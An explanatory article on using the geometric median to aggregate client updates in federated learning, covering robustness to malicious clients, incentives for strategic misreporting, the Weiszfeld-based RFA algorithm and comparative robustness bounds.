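# The Geometric Median in Federated Learning: Robustness to Malicious Updates and Incentives to Misreport

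## Federated learning and the two ways a client can mislead it

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the many participants who hold it. Each participant, or client, computes on its own data and sends a central server only a vector of numbers, its update. The server combines the updates into a single vector and uses that to improve the model. Servers usually take the average, but a single client can move the average to any value it chooses. A much-studied alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest sum of distances to the reported vectors. It withstands sabotage by a minority of clients but is less reliable against a client that just wants the model to suit itself, because such a client can sometimes get closer to what it wants by sending a false update.

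McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the name "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph on their phones is excellent training data, but it includes private information such as passwords. Google now uses federated learning to train models for its phone keyboard, Gboard. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes an English language model trained over 5,000 rounds with 6,500 devices in each. Hospitals have a similar problem for different reasons. As Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, the total number of patients may be large, but their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily pool them. *Federated modular clinical decision support networks for collaborative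 learning in resource-limited settings* describes a recent medical system with 30 health facilities as its clients.

### One round of training

Training proceeds in rounds, and in its simplest form a round goes like this:

1. The server picks some of the clients at random and sends them the current model, which is a long list of parameters, w.
2. Each chosen client computes a gradient g from its own data. This vector points in the direction in which the model's error on that data grows fastest, so the client would like w to move the opposite way.
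3. Each client sends its vector to the server.
4. The server averages the vectors, giving more weight to clients with more data, and replaces w with w − ηḡ, where ḡ is the average and η is a small step size.

The server then broadcasts the new model and the next round begins. McMahan and colleagues also proposed a version called Federated Averaging, which needs far fewer rounds. In this version, each client takes many small steps on its own and sends back the resulting parameters. With one local step per client, the two versions are equivalent, because averaging the moved models gives the old model moved by the average step. In both versions, a function called the aggregation rule combines many vectors into one.

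Two features of the round cause problems later. The first is that honest clients have different data, which is called heterogeneity. People type different things, and a rural clinic sees different patients from a city hospital, so honest updates point in different directions even when every client follows the protocol. The server therefore cannot conclude that a client lied just because its update looks unusual.

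A client computes its update and reports it in separate steps. In *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) describe a round in which the client first computes an internal update and then sends a vector to the server. That vector may equal the update, hide part of it for privacy, or be chosen for its effect. The server sees only the vector, so it has no direct way to check that it was computed from any data.

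### How one client takes over the average

Suppose five clients with equal weight send updates that are points in the plane. Four are honest and report (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), which sum to zero. If the fifth wants the average to be some point t, it sends 5t, and the average is 5t/5 = t. For example, it sends (50, 15) to get (10, 3). This works for any t, however far away.

The honest reports cancel in this example, but the attack doesn't depend on that. With n clients, the last one can work out the sum of the others' vectors and send nt minus that sum, which makes the average t. Unequal weights don't prevent this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, gave a one-line proof that if the server uses any fixed weighted sum with no zero weights, a single client can force the result to be any vector. Adding more clients doesn't prevent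 it either, since a liar among 6,500 equally weighted phones only has to send a longer vector. The server could limit the damage by rejecting very long vectors, but a client could still pull the average its way with a vector just inside the limit.

A malicious client must know what the other clients sent to control the aggregate exactly, but it can ruin the model without that knowledge by sending a large enough vector in any direction.

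The average is the point with the smallest sum of *squared* distances to the reports. Squaring makes the farthest reports count the most, which is one way to see why the average is fragile. An obvious repair is to pick the reported vector with the smallest sum of squared distances to the rest. Blanchard and colleagues showed that this rule withstands one bad client but fails against two. Suppose two colluding clients join the four honest ones above, and one sends (500, 0) while the other sends (100, 0). The first colluder's extreme report pulls the average of all six reports to exactly (100, 0), where the second colluder's report lies. Since the average minimises the sum of squared distances, the rule picks the second colluder's report.

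### Sabotage and self-interest

Who would do this? There are two quite different answers, and researchers have built largely separate theories on them.

A **Byzantine client** may send the server anything. The term comes from the study of unreliable computer networks and implies nothing about motive. The client might be a phone that somebody has hijacked, or one with a broken sensor or a hardware bug. *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui, 2019) lists such faults alongside deliberate attack. To be safe, theorists assume the worst. In the model of Blanchard and colleagues, Byzantine clients know the aggregation rule, see the vectors that all the others send, and can plan together. The theory normally also assumes that fewer than half of the clients are Byzantine. Some such limit is hard to avoid, because if the clients split into two equal groups that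 send conflicting vectors, the server cannot tell from the vectors alone which group is honest.

A **strategic client** has a target vector, the aggregate it would most like to see, and misreports if that brings the actual aggregate closer to the target. One motivating example in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2023) is content moderation. People disagree about which posts a platform should remove, label with a warning or promote, and activists, companies and politicians would all like a shared model to favor their views. El-Mhamdi and colleagues assume that *every* client has a target and will misreport if it helps, so there is no honest majority to rely on.

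A strategic client can mislead the server without meaning to harm anyone. For example, a hospital with mostly elderly patients may join a federation to get good predictions for its own patients. *Incentivizing Truthful Collaboration in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Chakarov, Tsoy et al., 2024) showed that when the server averages updates, a difference in data is enough to give such a client a reason to exaggerate. In one of its examples, the model is a single number, and four clients would ideally have it at 0, 1, 2 and 0.5. The error of the client that wants 2 rises three times as steeply as the others'. Honest training settles at 1.25. If the client that wants 0 multiplies each of its gradients by three, training settles at about 0.94. That client's error drops from 1.56 to 0.88, while the error of the client that wants 2 rises from 3.69 to 5.39.

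A client's gain from exaggerating its gradients depends on how many other clients there are and whether they exaggerate too. In *Gradient Manipulation in Distributed Stochastic Gradient Descent with Strategic Agents*, Chen and Wang (2026) analysed N clients that jointly estimate a mean by exchanging parameters with their neighbours, without a server. If one client inflates its gradients by a factor a in every round, the distance between the final estimate and that client's own mean is N/(a + N − 1) times what it would have been had the client been honest. With ten clients, inflating elevenfold halves the distance. Chakarov and colleagues studied a related game in which every client chooses its own scaling factor. They found that with many clients the exaggeration does not cancel out, because on average clients put too much weight on themselves, and all of them end up with a larger error than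 if everybody had been truthful.

Chen and Wang also mention a firm that adds noise to what it shares so that its competitors' models get worse. The firm is self-interested in the everyday sense, but it is not steering towards a particular aggregate. A theory built on target vectors therefore does not cover it, and the server has to treat it as Byzantine.

The idea of a target vector also involves an assumption about what clients want. In the theory, a client is honest if it reports its target, but under the training protocol it is honest if it reports the update it computed from its data. These definitions agree if the client wants the model to change in this round by exactly the update it computed. That is reasonable for the hospital, at least as a first approximation, but nothing in the protocol guarantees it.

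### Two demands, and a rule that meets both on a line

An aggregation rule should therefore do two things. It should prevent a minority of clients from wrecking the result, whatever they send. It should also make honest reporting each client's best policy, whatever the others report; a rule that does this is called strategyproof.

Neither robustness nor strategyproofness implies the other. Suppose the reports are single numbers and the server always takes the smallest. *Strategyproof Aggregation in Euclidean Spaces* (Jia, 2026) uses this rule as an example of one that is strategyproof but lets a single report move the outcome arbitrarily far. A client whose target lies above the minimum can only lower the minimum, which moves it further from the target, so the client has no reason to lie. But if one broken phone reports minus a billion, the outcome becomes minus a billion.

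The ordinary median does better for single numbers. Suppose five moderation groups must agree on one threshold between 0 and 100, and a platform removes any post that scores above it. Their targets are 10, 20, 40, 50 and 90.

Under averaging, honest reports give 42. The group that wants 50 can report 90 instead, and the average becomes exactly 50.

Under the median, honest reports give 40. The group that wants 50 faces four other reports of 10, 20, 40 and 90. If it reports anything above 40, the median stays at 40. If it reports a number between 20 and 40, that number becomes the median, and if it reports less than 20, the median is 20. It can therefore only get a result from 20 to 40, and the closest of these to 50 is 40, which it gets by telling the truth. The same reasoning applies to every client. A client whose target is above or below the median can only leave the median unchanged or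 move it further from that target, and the client in the middle already has what it wants. This holds whatever the others report, whether or not they are honest.

The median also limits the effect of sabotage. Suppose attackers take over two of the five groups and have each report a million. If they control the groups at 50 and 90, the median stays at 40. If they control the groups at 10 and 20, the median moves from 40 to 90, which is still a value an honest group asked for. As long as the bad reports are a minority, the median cannot leave the range of the honest ones. If the attackers control three groups, the median is a million.

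When the number of reports is even, there are two middle values, and taking the point halfway between them, as is commonly done, makes manipulation possible again. In the smallest case, given by El-Mhamdi and colleagues, two clients want 0 and 1. The midpoint is 0.5, but the client that wants 0 can get it by reporting −1. The economist Hervé Moulin's remedy was in essence to add a fictitious report to make the total odd.

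Research on misreporting to a median is much older than federated learning. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) credits Duncan Black with the first proof, in 1948, that no voter gains by misreporting to a median. In *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, Moulin (1980) argued that strategic considerations justify the median's central place among voting rules on a line. Economists mostly studied where to put a public facility, such as a school on a long street. In *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems*, Chan, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues (2021) explain that the median also minimizes the total distance to everyone's preferred location, because moving the facility away from it in either direction takes it further from more than half of the people and closer to fewer than half.

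Updates, however, contain many numbers. Even a small network that McMahan and colleagues used to recognise handwritten digits has 1,663,370 parameters, and misreporting can help a client as soon as there are two. On a line, a client can push the result only towards its target or away from it, and the median makes neither useful. In a plane, it can also push sideways, which sometimes brings the result nearer the target than an honest report would. There is also no longer a single obvious median. Taking the ordinary median of each coordinate separately keeps the rule strategyproof, but the resulting point does not always minimise the total distance to the updates. The geometric median minimises that distance by definition but, as Kim and Roush showed in 1984, is not strategyproof.

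## The geometric median: what it computes and how a server computes it

Suppose m clients send the vectors w₁, …, wₘ. Their geometric median is the point z that minimises the total distance

‖z − w₁‖ + ‖z − w₂‖ + … + ‖z − wₘ‖,

where ‖z − w‖ is the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance from z to w. If the server wants clients with more data to count for more, it multiplies each distance by a positive weight, αₖ for client k. For single numbers, the geometric median is the ordinary median.

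### One unit of force per report

The geometric median can be pictured as the resting point of a ring at z, with a rope running from it to every report. Each rope pulls with one unit of force, however long it is. If the ropes instead behaved like springs, which pull harder the further they stretch, the ring would come to rest at the average.

El-Mhamdi and colleagues derive this picture from the formula. The gradient of the distance ‖z − w‖ is a unit vector along the line through z and w, and these vectors sum to zero where the total distance is smallest. They regard this as a principle of fairness, "one voter, one vote with a unit force".

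Take the four honest clients from before, who report (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), and let a malicious fifth client send (100, 0). The average is (20, 0), far from anything an honest client sent. The geometric median must lie on the horizontal axis, because the reports are symmetric about it. Call it (x, 0), with x between 0 and 1. The pulls of (1, 0) and (−1, 0) cancel there. The malicious report pulls to the right with force 1. The reports (0, 1) and (0, −1) pull back to the left, each with a horizontal force of x/√(1 + x²). The ring is therefore at rest when

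2x/√(1 + x²) = 1,

which gives x = 1/√3, or about 0.58.

The number 100 does not appear in this equation, so the median would stay at (0.58, 0) if the fifth client sent (2, 0) or (1,000,000, 0) instead. Only the report's direction from the median matters. If the client sends (0, 100), the median moves to (0, 0.58). The further away a report is, the further it has to move sideways to turn its pull by the same angle. At a distance of 100, a sideways step of one unit turns the pull by about half a degree.

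The one exception to the unit force is a report that the ring sits exactly on. That report has no direction in which to pull, but it can hold the ring in place against any force of up to one unit. Suppose a second malicious client joins the first at (100, 0). Together they pull to the right with force 2. The reports at (0, 1) and (0, −1) are too weak to balance that force anywhere between (0, 0) and (1, 0), so the ring slides to the honest report at (1, 0). There the other five reports pull with force 2 to the right and about 2.41 to the left. The difference is less than one unit, so the ring stays, and the geometric median is exactly (1, 0). The average of the six reports is (33.3, 0).

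With an even number of reports on a line, every point between the two middle ones is a geometric median. El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the median is unique if the reports do not all lie on one line. This is because, as z moves along a straight line, its distance to any report off that line follows a curve that bends upwards everywhere, and adding such a curve to the other distances leaves a single lowest point. Updates with thousands of coordinates are very unlikely to all lie on one line, and Pillutla and colleagues assume that they don't.

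### How the coordinate-wise median differs

The coordinate-wise median takes the ordinary median of each coordinate separately. In the example with one malicious client, the first coordinates are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 100, and the second are 0, 0, 1, −1 and 0. Both medians are 0, so the result is (0, 0), which is the exact centre of the honest reports and better than the geometric median's result.

That success depends on the orientation of the axes. If we rotate all five reports by 45 degrees, the honest ones are at (±0.71, ±0.71) and the malicious one is at (70.7, 70.7). The first coordinates are now −0.71, −0.71, 0.71, 0.71 and 70.7, with a median of 0.71, and the second coordinates have the same median. The coordinate-wise median has moved to (0.71, 0.71), which is 1 unit from the honest centre. The geometric median has rotated with the reports and is still 0.58 from the centre. As El-Mhamdi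 and colleagues point out, the geometric median always rotates or reflects with the reports because it depends only on distances, which rotations and reflections don't change.

*The quarter median* (2022) notes that rescaling each coordinate separately rescales the coordinate-wise median in the same way, but this does not hold for the geometric median. In an example from El-Mhamdi and colleagues, three reports form an equilateral triangle around (0, 0), with one corner at (1, 0), and their geometric median is (0, 0). Stretching the vertical axis by about 15% puts the other two corners at (−0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1). The stretch leaves the point (0, 0) in place, but the geometric median moves to about (0.08, 0). The relative sizes of a neural network's parameters therefore matter. If updates to one layer are much larger than updates to another, the larger ones dominate the distances and largely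 determine the direction in which each client pulls the median.

The geometric median also stays within the convex hull of the reports, which is the set of all their weighted averages. If a point is outside the hull, some plane separates it from every report, so the pulls on it all have a component towards that plane and cannot cancel. The coordinate-wise median can lie outside the hull. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of three clients that report (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Two of the three values in every coordinate are 0, so the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), whereas the geometric median is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). If these are updates, each would raise a different parameter, but the coordinate-wise median raises none of them. Clients with very different data may well send updates of this kind. Staying within the hull does not by itself protect against malicious reports,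 because the hull includes them too.

### Finding the point by repeated averaging

Unlike the average, the geometric median has no general formula that a server could simply evaluate. The balance of forces does suggest a procedure, though. With weights, the pulls cancel when the vectors αₖ(wₖ − z)/‖z − wₖ‖ sum to zero. Rearranging gives

z = (β₁w₁ + … + βₘwₘ)/(β₁ + … + βₘ), where βₖ = αₖ/‖z − wₖ‖.

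The geometric median is thus a weighted average in which the server divides each report's weight by the report's distance from the median. This is circular, because the server needs the median to compute the weights. In 1937 Endre Weiszfeld published a way around this, which is to guess z, compute the weights from the guess, take the weighted average as the next guess, and repeat.

Pillutla and colleagues adapted this method to federated learning under the name RFA, for robust federated aggregation. Clients train locally as in Federated Averaging and report whole parameter vectors rather than gradients. The server then makes several passes, each of which goes as follows:

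1. The server sends its current guess z to the clients.
2. Each client measures the distance from z to its own vector wₖ and computes βₖ = αₖ/max(ν, ‖z − wₖ‖), where ν is a tiny positive number. Pillutla and colleagues use 10⁻⁶.
3. The server obtains the weighted average of the vectors wₖ with weights βₖ, and this becomes the new guess.

The clients' vectors stay fixed throughout, and only the weights change.

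Without the floor ν, a guess very close to some report wₖ leads to division by almost zero, and a guess exactly on wₖ stays there whether or not wₖ is the median. Programmers had long added such a floor as a practical fix. Pillutla and colleagues showed that the procedure with the floor exactly minimises a slightly different function, in which a smooth bowl of radius ν replaces the sharp point that each distance has at zero. They therefore call it the smoothed Weiszfeld algorithm. The change alters the weighted mean distance by at most ν/2, which is negligible for ν = 10⁻⁶.

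They also proved how fast the guesses improve. Scale the weights αₖ so that they sum to one. After t passes, the weighted mean distance from the guess to the reports exceeds its minimum by at most

2‖z₀ − z*‖²/(ν̄t) + ν/2,

where z₀ is the first guess, z* is the true median, and ν̄ is the smallest distance between any guess so far and any report (or ν, if that is larger). Doubling the number of passes halves the first term. If the median doesn't coincide with a report and ν is small enough, the second term disappears.

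This bound alone guarantees little after three passes. In the example with (100, 0), a server that starts from (0, 0) gets guesses of about 0.25, 0.38 and 0.45 on the horizontal axis, approaching the median at 0.58. After the third pass, the bound allows the mean distance to be 0.36 above its minimum, but it is only about 0.002 above. The mean distance changes very little near the median, so a guess that hasn't yet reached the median can still bring the mean distance close to its minimum.

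Pillutla and colleagues likewise found that the algorithm is much faster in practice than the bound. They froze training partway through for three models and ran the algorithm on the clients' parameters, and it reached a good solution within three to five passes. When they varied the number of passes during training, fewer passes made training faster if few clients were corrupted, but more passes worked better if many were. They chose three as a compromise. Since plain averaging takes one pass, RFA needs three times as much communication.

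When the server runs only three passes, the starting guess matters. If it starts from the average and the malicious report is at (100, 0), the guesses go from 20 to 5.9, 1.6 and 0.74, which is acceptable. If the malicious report is at (1,000,000, 0), they go from 200,000 to about 59,000, 15,000 and 3,900. The exact median is the same in both cases, but in the second the server is still far from it after three passes. The bound reflects this by including the square of ‖z₀ − z*‖. A server can avoid the problem by starting from the current model, which this round's reports can't influence and which is usually close to the honest reports.

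### Each pass as a secure average

Clients compute their own weights to protect privacy, so that the server doesn't have to see their individual updates. An update can reveal a good deal about the data behind it, sometimes enough to reconstruct training examples. Many federated systems therefore use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that reveals only the combined result to the server. In a common design, every pair of clients agrees on some random numbers, which one client adds to its vector and the other subtracts. Each masked vector looks like noise, but the masks cancel when the server adds the vectors together.

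Such protocols compute sums well but handle most other operations poorly. A server that receives only masked vectors cannot measure distances between them or sort their coordinates. RFA avoids this problem because each pass needs only a weighted average. Each client has z and its own wₖ, so it can compute βₖ itself. The protocol then sums the products βₖwₖ and, separately, the weights βₖ, and the server obtains the quotient of the two sums, which is the new guess. The server cannot read any individual vector or weight, but it obtains three averages per round instead of one. Pillutla and colleagues chose this approach partly because building a new secure protocol for a robust rule would take an immense engineering effort, while RFA can use an existing one.

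The drawback is that the server has to trust the clients during aggregation. In the earlier example, the malicious client is at (100, 0). If the server's guess is (0, 0), the four honest clients are at distance 1 and the malicious one is at distance 100, so it should give itself a hundredth of an honest client's weight. If it claims a thousand times an honest client's weight instead, the next guess is (99.6, 0). A false weight in the last pass alone is enough to decide the outcome. The server can't see the false weight because the masks that protect honest clients' privacy also hide it.

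Pillutla and colleagues state this limit explicitly. A corrupted client may have faulty hardware, poison its data before or during training, or replace its entire training procedure and report any vector it likes. But it must then keep that vector fixed and compute its weights correctly. They call clients "Byzantine" only if they also cheat during aggregation, and they exclude such clients because they can defeat any rule built only from secure averages, just as they can defeat plain averaging.

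This assumption is strange, because an attacker who can rewrite the training code on a phone can presumably rewrite the aggregation code too. It fits accidental faults and poisoned data much better than it fits a hijacked device. Pillutla and colleagues suggest that the aggregation code could be protected by secure enclaves, which are areas of a processor whose code the device's owner can't alter.

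A client can also lie in a simpler way, by overstating how much data it has, which increases its weight αₖ and therefore its pull on the median. *Approximate Agreement Algorithms for Byzantine Collaborative Learning* (Cambus, Melnyk and colleagues, 2025) mentions a known attack in which clients claim to have more data than everyone else. Giving all clients the same weight prevents this, but then a clinic with 90 patients counts for as much as a hospital with 70,000.

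If the server gives up secure aggregation, the problem of false weights goes away. Each client uploads its vector once, and the server can then run any number of passes on its own machine. Much of the theory of the geometric median's robustness covers this situation, in which the server computes the median correctly from whatever vectors it receives. Those results do not automatically apply to RFA with secure aggregation.

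### Proofs of honest weights

Recent work tries to keep the updates secret without trusting the clients. One approach, used in *ByzSFL* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), has clients compute their own weights and prove that they did so correctly. The clients use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a verifier that a computation is correct without revealing its inputs. They encrypt their updates with a scheme that lets the server do little more than add. More powerful encryption would let the server compute the weights itself, but it is often at least 85 times slower. Fan and colleagues report that their system is about 100 times as fast as earlier robust and encrypted systems.

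Their weights come from FLTrust, not the geometric median. In FLTrust, the server computes a reference update from a small trusted dataset, and each client's weight depends on how closely the direction of its update matches the reference. A version for RFA would require each client to prove that it had divided by the right distance and had used the same vector in every pass. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) requires a proof from the aggregator instead of the clients. Clients publish commitments to their updates, which bind them to a value without revealing it, and the aggregator proves that it filtered and averaged the committed updates correctly. This system also filters by direction and does not compute a median.

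### Medians without a server

Other work removes the server, so clients send their vectors to one another and each computes its own aggregate. A Byzantine client can then send its vector to some clients and not to others, so that honest clients compute medians of different sets. The honest clients need several rounds of exchange to bring their results close together, a goal called approximate agreement.

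Cambus and colleagues studied how closely an algorithm can approximate the geometric median of the honest clients' vectors when up to t of the n clients are Byzantine. An honest client can't tell which n − t vectors to trust, so the best it can do is consider the geometric median of every possible group of n − t. The radius of the smallest ball containing all these candidates measures the unavoidable uncertainty in the answer. A good algorithm's output should lie within a small multiple of that radius from the honest vectors' geometric median.

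Several established methods fail this test. In the most natural-looking one, each client picks the n − t vectors that lie closest together and moves to their geometric median. Cambus and colleagues showed that this may never lead to agreement. In their example, half of the honest clients start at one point and half at another, and the Byzantine clients split themselves between the same two points. Each Byzantine client sends its vector only to the honest clients at its own point. Each half of the honest clients then sees a majority at its own point and stays there every round.

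In their own algorithm, each client computes two boxes. For the first, the trusted box, it discards enough of the highest and lowest values in each coordinate to be sure that the rest lie within the range of the honest ones. The second is the smallest box that contains all the candidate medians. The client then moves to the midpoint of the overlap between the two boxes and repeats the exchange. The spread of the honest clients' positions at least halves each time, so they converge, provided that fewer than a third of all clients are Byzantine. The result is within 2√d times the unavoidable radius, where d is the number of coordinates.

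That guarantee is weak for real models, because 2√d is about 2,580 for the digit-recognition network mentioned earlier, which has 1,663,370 parameters. The number of candidate medians is also a problem. There are 45 if two of ten clients may be Byzantine, but more than 10²³ if 25 of a hundred may be.

Cambus and colleagues tested the algorithm with ten clients learning to recognise handwritten digits from mildly heterogeneous data. One client reversed the sign of its gradients. The box algorithm reached 78.8% accuracy, while methods based on averages did not converge. The method that can in theory fail to reach agreement achieved 77.8%, so that worst case apparently did not arise under this fairly simple attack. With very heterogeneous data, both kinds of method failed.

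*Giskard* (Touat, Sabater et al., 2026) also does without a server, and it keeps the updates secret. It computes the coordinate-wise median, because clients can find an ordinary median just by counting. Suppose all values of one coordinate lie between −1 and 1. The clients count how many are at most 0. If more than half are, the median is at most 0, and they next count how many are at most −0.5. Each count halves the interval, so ten counts locate the median to within about 0.002.

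Every client answers each question with a 1 for yes or a 0 for no. It splits its answer into pieces and gives them to the members of a small committee. The committee can add up everyone's answers from these pieces, but a few colluding members learn nothing from theirs. The committee also checks that each hidden answer b is 0 or 1 by verifying that b(1 − b) = 0, so a lying client can change a count by at most one. The committees are arranged in a tree and pass their totals upwards. The top committee adds random noise so that the published count reveals little about any single client, then announces the next question. The protocol works as long as fewer than a quarter of the clients are Byzantine.

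Touat and colleagues considered RFA's geometric median for the same design and judged it a poor fit. The tree of committees could do the averaging. But a client's contribution is a weight multiplied by a long vector, and no check that takes as little computation as b(1 − b) = 0 limits what it can contain. The distances and divisions also take a lot of computation on hidden data.

Even the simpler rule requires clients to exchange a lot of data. For a million clients, a tenth of them Byzantine, Touat and colleagues calculate that the busiest client would send and receive about two terabytes to find the median of a single coordinate with ten questions. Nearly 90% of that traffic comes from generating the noise. With a thousand clients, the total is 392 gigabytes. The tree is still a large improvement on using one committee for the whole network, whose busiest member would carry 722 times the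 load with a million clients, 1% of them Byzantine. But the traffic grows in proportion to the number of coordinates, so the method is far from practical for a model with a million parameters.

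## How much protection the geometric median guarantees

Statisticians often measure a rule's robustness by its breakdown point, the smallest share of corrupted reports that can move the result arbitrarily far. For an average of n reports, the breakdown point is 1/n, because one corrupted report is enough. For the geometric median it is one half, and *Transformed Fréchet Means for Robust Estimation in Hadamard Spaces* (2025) proves the same value for a wide class of related estimators.

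The ring and ropes show why half is the limit. Suppose S malicious clients all report the same distant point. If the ring sits on that point, their reports together can hold it there against any force of up to S units. The T honest clients pull with at most T units, so if S is at least T, the ring stays where the malicious clients want it, however far away that is. (If all reports lie on one line and exactly half are corrupt, several points tie for the median, and the outcome depends on which one the server picks. *A data-based notion of quantiles on Hadamard spaces* (2025) disputes an older exact formula because of such choices.)

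A breakdown point of one half means only that a malicious minority cannot move the result arbitrarily far. A bounded shift can still make the model useless, so the size of the largest possible shift also matters.

### How far a minority can pull the median

El-Mhamdi and colleagues prove how much protection the geometric median guarantees, adapting a proof by the statisticians Lopuhaä and Rousseeuw. Let g be the geometric median of the honest reports alone, and let Δ be the distance from g to the farthest honest report, so that all honest reports lie in a ball of radius Δ around g.

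Now put the ring at a point z outside the ball, at distance r from g. Seen from z, the whole ball fits inside a cone that points at g and has a half-angle α, where sin α = Δ/r. Every honest rope runs inside this cone, so at least cos α of its unit force points towards g. Together the honest clients pull towards g with a force of at least

T cos α = T√(1 − Δ²/r²).

The malicious clients can do no better than pull straight away from g with force S. The ring can therefore rest at z only if T√(1 − Δ²/r²) ≤ S, which rearranges to

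r ≤ Δ/√(1 − S²/T²).

If 10% of the clients are malicious, the result stays within 1.006Δ of g. This bound rises to 1.11Δ at 30%, 1.34Δ at 40% and 3.6Δ at 49%.

The factor is 1 even when there are no malicious clients, so a factor of 1.006 keeps the result in or near the region of the honest reports but doesn't guarantee that it is near g. A tiny minority can move the median across that region. Suppose 101 honest clients report points on a line, 51 of them at −1 and 50 at 1. Their median is −1. If two malicious clients also report 1, there are 52 reports at 1 and 51 at −1, so the median moves to 1. Here Δ is 2, so 2% of the clients have moved the result almost as far as the bound allows. The guarantee is strong when the honest clients broadly agree, because Δ is then small, but one honest client with very unusual data is enough to weaken it.

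The proof uses g only as the centre of a ball that contains the honest reports. Any other centre works, provided Δ is the distance from that centre to the farthest honest report. This makes the argument useful for training, where the natural centre is the best possible model.

### From one aggregate to a trained model

Pillutla and colleagues bound the loss of the model that the server obtains in one round of RFA. Let F(w) be the average loss of a model with parameters w, let w* be the best parameters, and let θ be the corrupted clients' share of the total weight. If z is the aggregate, then

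F(z) − F(w*) ≤ L/(1 − 2θ)² · (4 max‖wₖ − w*‖² + ε²),

where the maximum runs over the honest clients, L limits how quickly the gradient of F can change, and ε measures how far the server stopped short of the exact median. The bound doesn't require F to be convex, so it covers neural networks whose gradients satisfy the condition on L.

The denominator makes the bound very large as θ approaches one half. With an exact median, the factor in front of max‖wₖ − w*‖² is 6.25L at 10% corruption, 25L at 30% and 10,000L at 49%. Much of the factor's size comes from the method of proof. The cone argument with w* as the centre gives a factor of L(1 − θ)²/(2 − 4θ), which is about 0.5L, 0.6L and 6.5L at the same corruption levels.

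Either way, the guarantee covers one round and depends on the honest client whose model is furthest from the best one. It doesn't show that training makes progress. For that, Pillutla and colleagues prove a convergence theorem with much stronger assumptions:

- All clients draw their data from the same distribution, so there is no heterogeneity.
- The model is a least-squares fit on fixed features. It is correct apart from random noise, and its loss has a single, well-defined minimum.
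- The server computes the exact geometric median, and each honest client reports the average of the second half of its local steps.

If fewer than half of all devices are corrupted and each round includes enough devices, with high probability the part of the error that comes from the starting point halves every round. A second part, which comes from noise in the data, vanishes if clients double their number of local steps every round and otherwise levels off.

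The guarantee can require many devices per round. The server picks devices at random, so an unlucky round might contain a corrupted majority even if only a quarter of all devices are corrupted. In an example from Pillutla and colleagues, a quarter of the devices are corrupted, training lasts 3.3 million rounds, and the required confidence is 99%. The theorem requires about 700 devices per round in this case, though training may work with fewer. A standard probability bound shows that about 140 devices per round are enough to make a corrupted majority unlikely to occur in any of those rounds. The rest of the 700 account for honest devices whose local training goes badly and for some slack in the proof.

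A keyboard model trained on 6,500 phones per round easily meets the requirement, but a federation of 30 health facilities does not. At 99% confidence, the theorem does not cover even one round with 30 clients when all of them are honest.

*Federated Learning Robust to Byzantine Attacks* (Zuo, Fan and colleagues, 2023) proves what looks like a stronger guarantee, that training with the geometric median reaches the best model exactly if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. But the proof assumes that each honest client's gradient is, on average, the gradient of the overall loss, and that its noise fades to zero at the best model. Under these assumptions, an honest client could reach the best model by training alone. When 30% of the clients are malicious, aggregation may multiply the squared distance to the best model by about 12 in the proof, and the clients have to take enough local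 steps to more than offset this. The result shows that attackers can't stop such clients from learning, but it doesn't show that the clients gain anything by joining the federation.

### A common yardstick for aggregation rules

These theorems are hard to compare with results for other rules, because each has its own assumptions. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed a standard that many later papers use. Suppose f of the n clients are malicious. A rule is (f, κ)-robust if, for any n reports and any group of n − f of them,

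‖aggregate − group's average‖² ≤ κ × group's variance,

where the variance is the mean squared distance from the group's reports to their average. The condition has to hold for every group of that size because the server can't tell which one is honest. A smaller κ is better.

The benchmark here is the honest clients' average rather than their geometric median, because the server normally wants to minimise the honest clients' average loss, and the gradient of that loss is the average of their gradients.

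The coefficient κ also bounds the error of the trained model. Suppose every honest client sends its full gradient each round, and the variance of the honest gradients never exceeds G². Allouah and colleagues proved that training then finds a model at which the squared length of the average honest gradient is at most 4κG² plus a term inversely proportional to the number of rounds. A gradient of zero would mean that no small change improves the model. The proof allows for non-convex losses. If G is zero, so that all honest clients have the same loss, the error approaches zero as training continues for any finite κ.

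They calculated κ for both medians and for two other well-known rules. The trimmed mean discards the f highest and f lowest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, picks the single report with the smallest sum of squared distances to its n − f nearest reports, including itself.

Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, point out that such constants are only upper bounds. They define a rule's true coefficient, κ*, as the smallest κ that works, and show that several constants researchers had considered tight are loose. They slightly lower the constant for Krum and give the first robustness proof for MultiKrum, a variant practitioners tend to prefer, which averages several of the reports that Krum ranks best.

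The table gives the best of these bounds, with h short for f/(n − 2f), and works them out for 101 clients.

| Rule | Proven bound on κ | 10 malicious | 30 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 4(1 + h)² | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 4(1 + h)² | 5.0 | 12.0 |
| Krum | 5.83(1 + h) | 6.5 | 10.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 6h(1 + h) | 0.83 | 7.6 |
| Lower limit for any rule | h | 0.12 | 0.73 |

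The trimmed mean guarantees more protection than either median or Krum when there are few attackers, because its κ falls towards zero with their share. For either median and for Krum, κ is at least 1/3 whenever there is an attacker. Allouah and colleagues prove this with an example similar to the one above, in which honest clients split almost evenly between two points and one malicious report decides the outcome. With one attacker among 101 clients, the guaranteed error 4κG² is about 16G² for the geometric median and 0.25G² for the trimmed mean.

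### The two medians compared

Unlike the geometric median, the coordinate-wise median is strategyproof. Because the two medians have identical entries, a server can choose the coordinate-wise median without accepting a weaker guarantee against sabotage.

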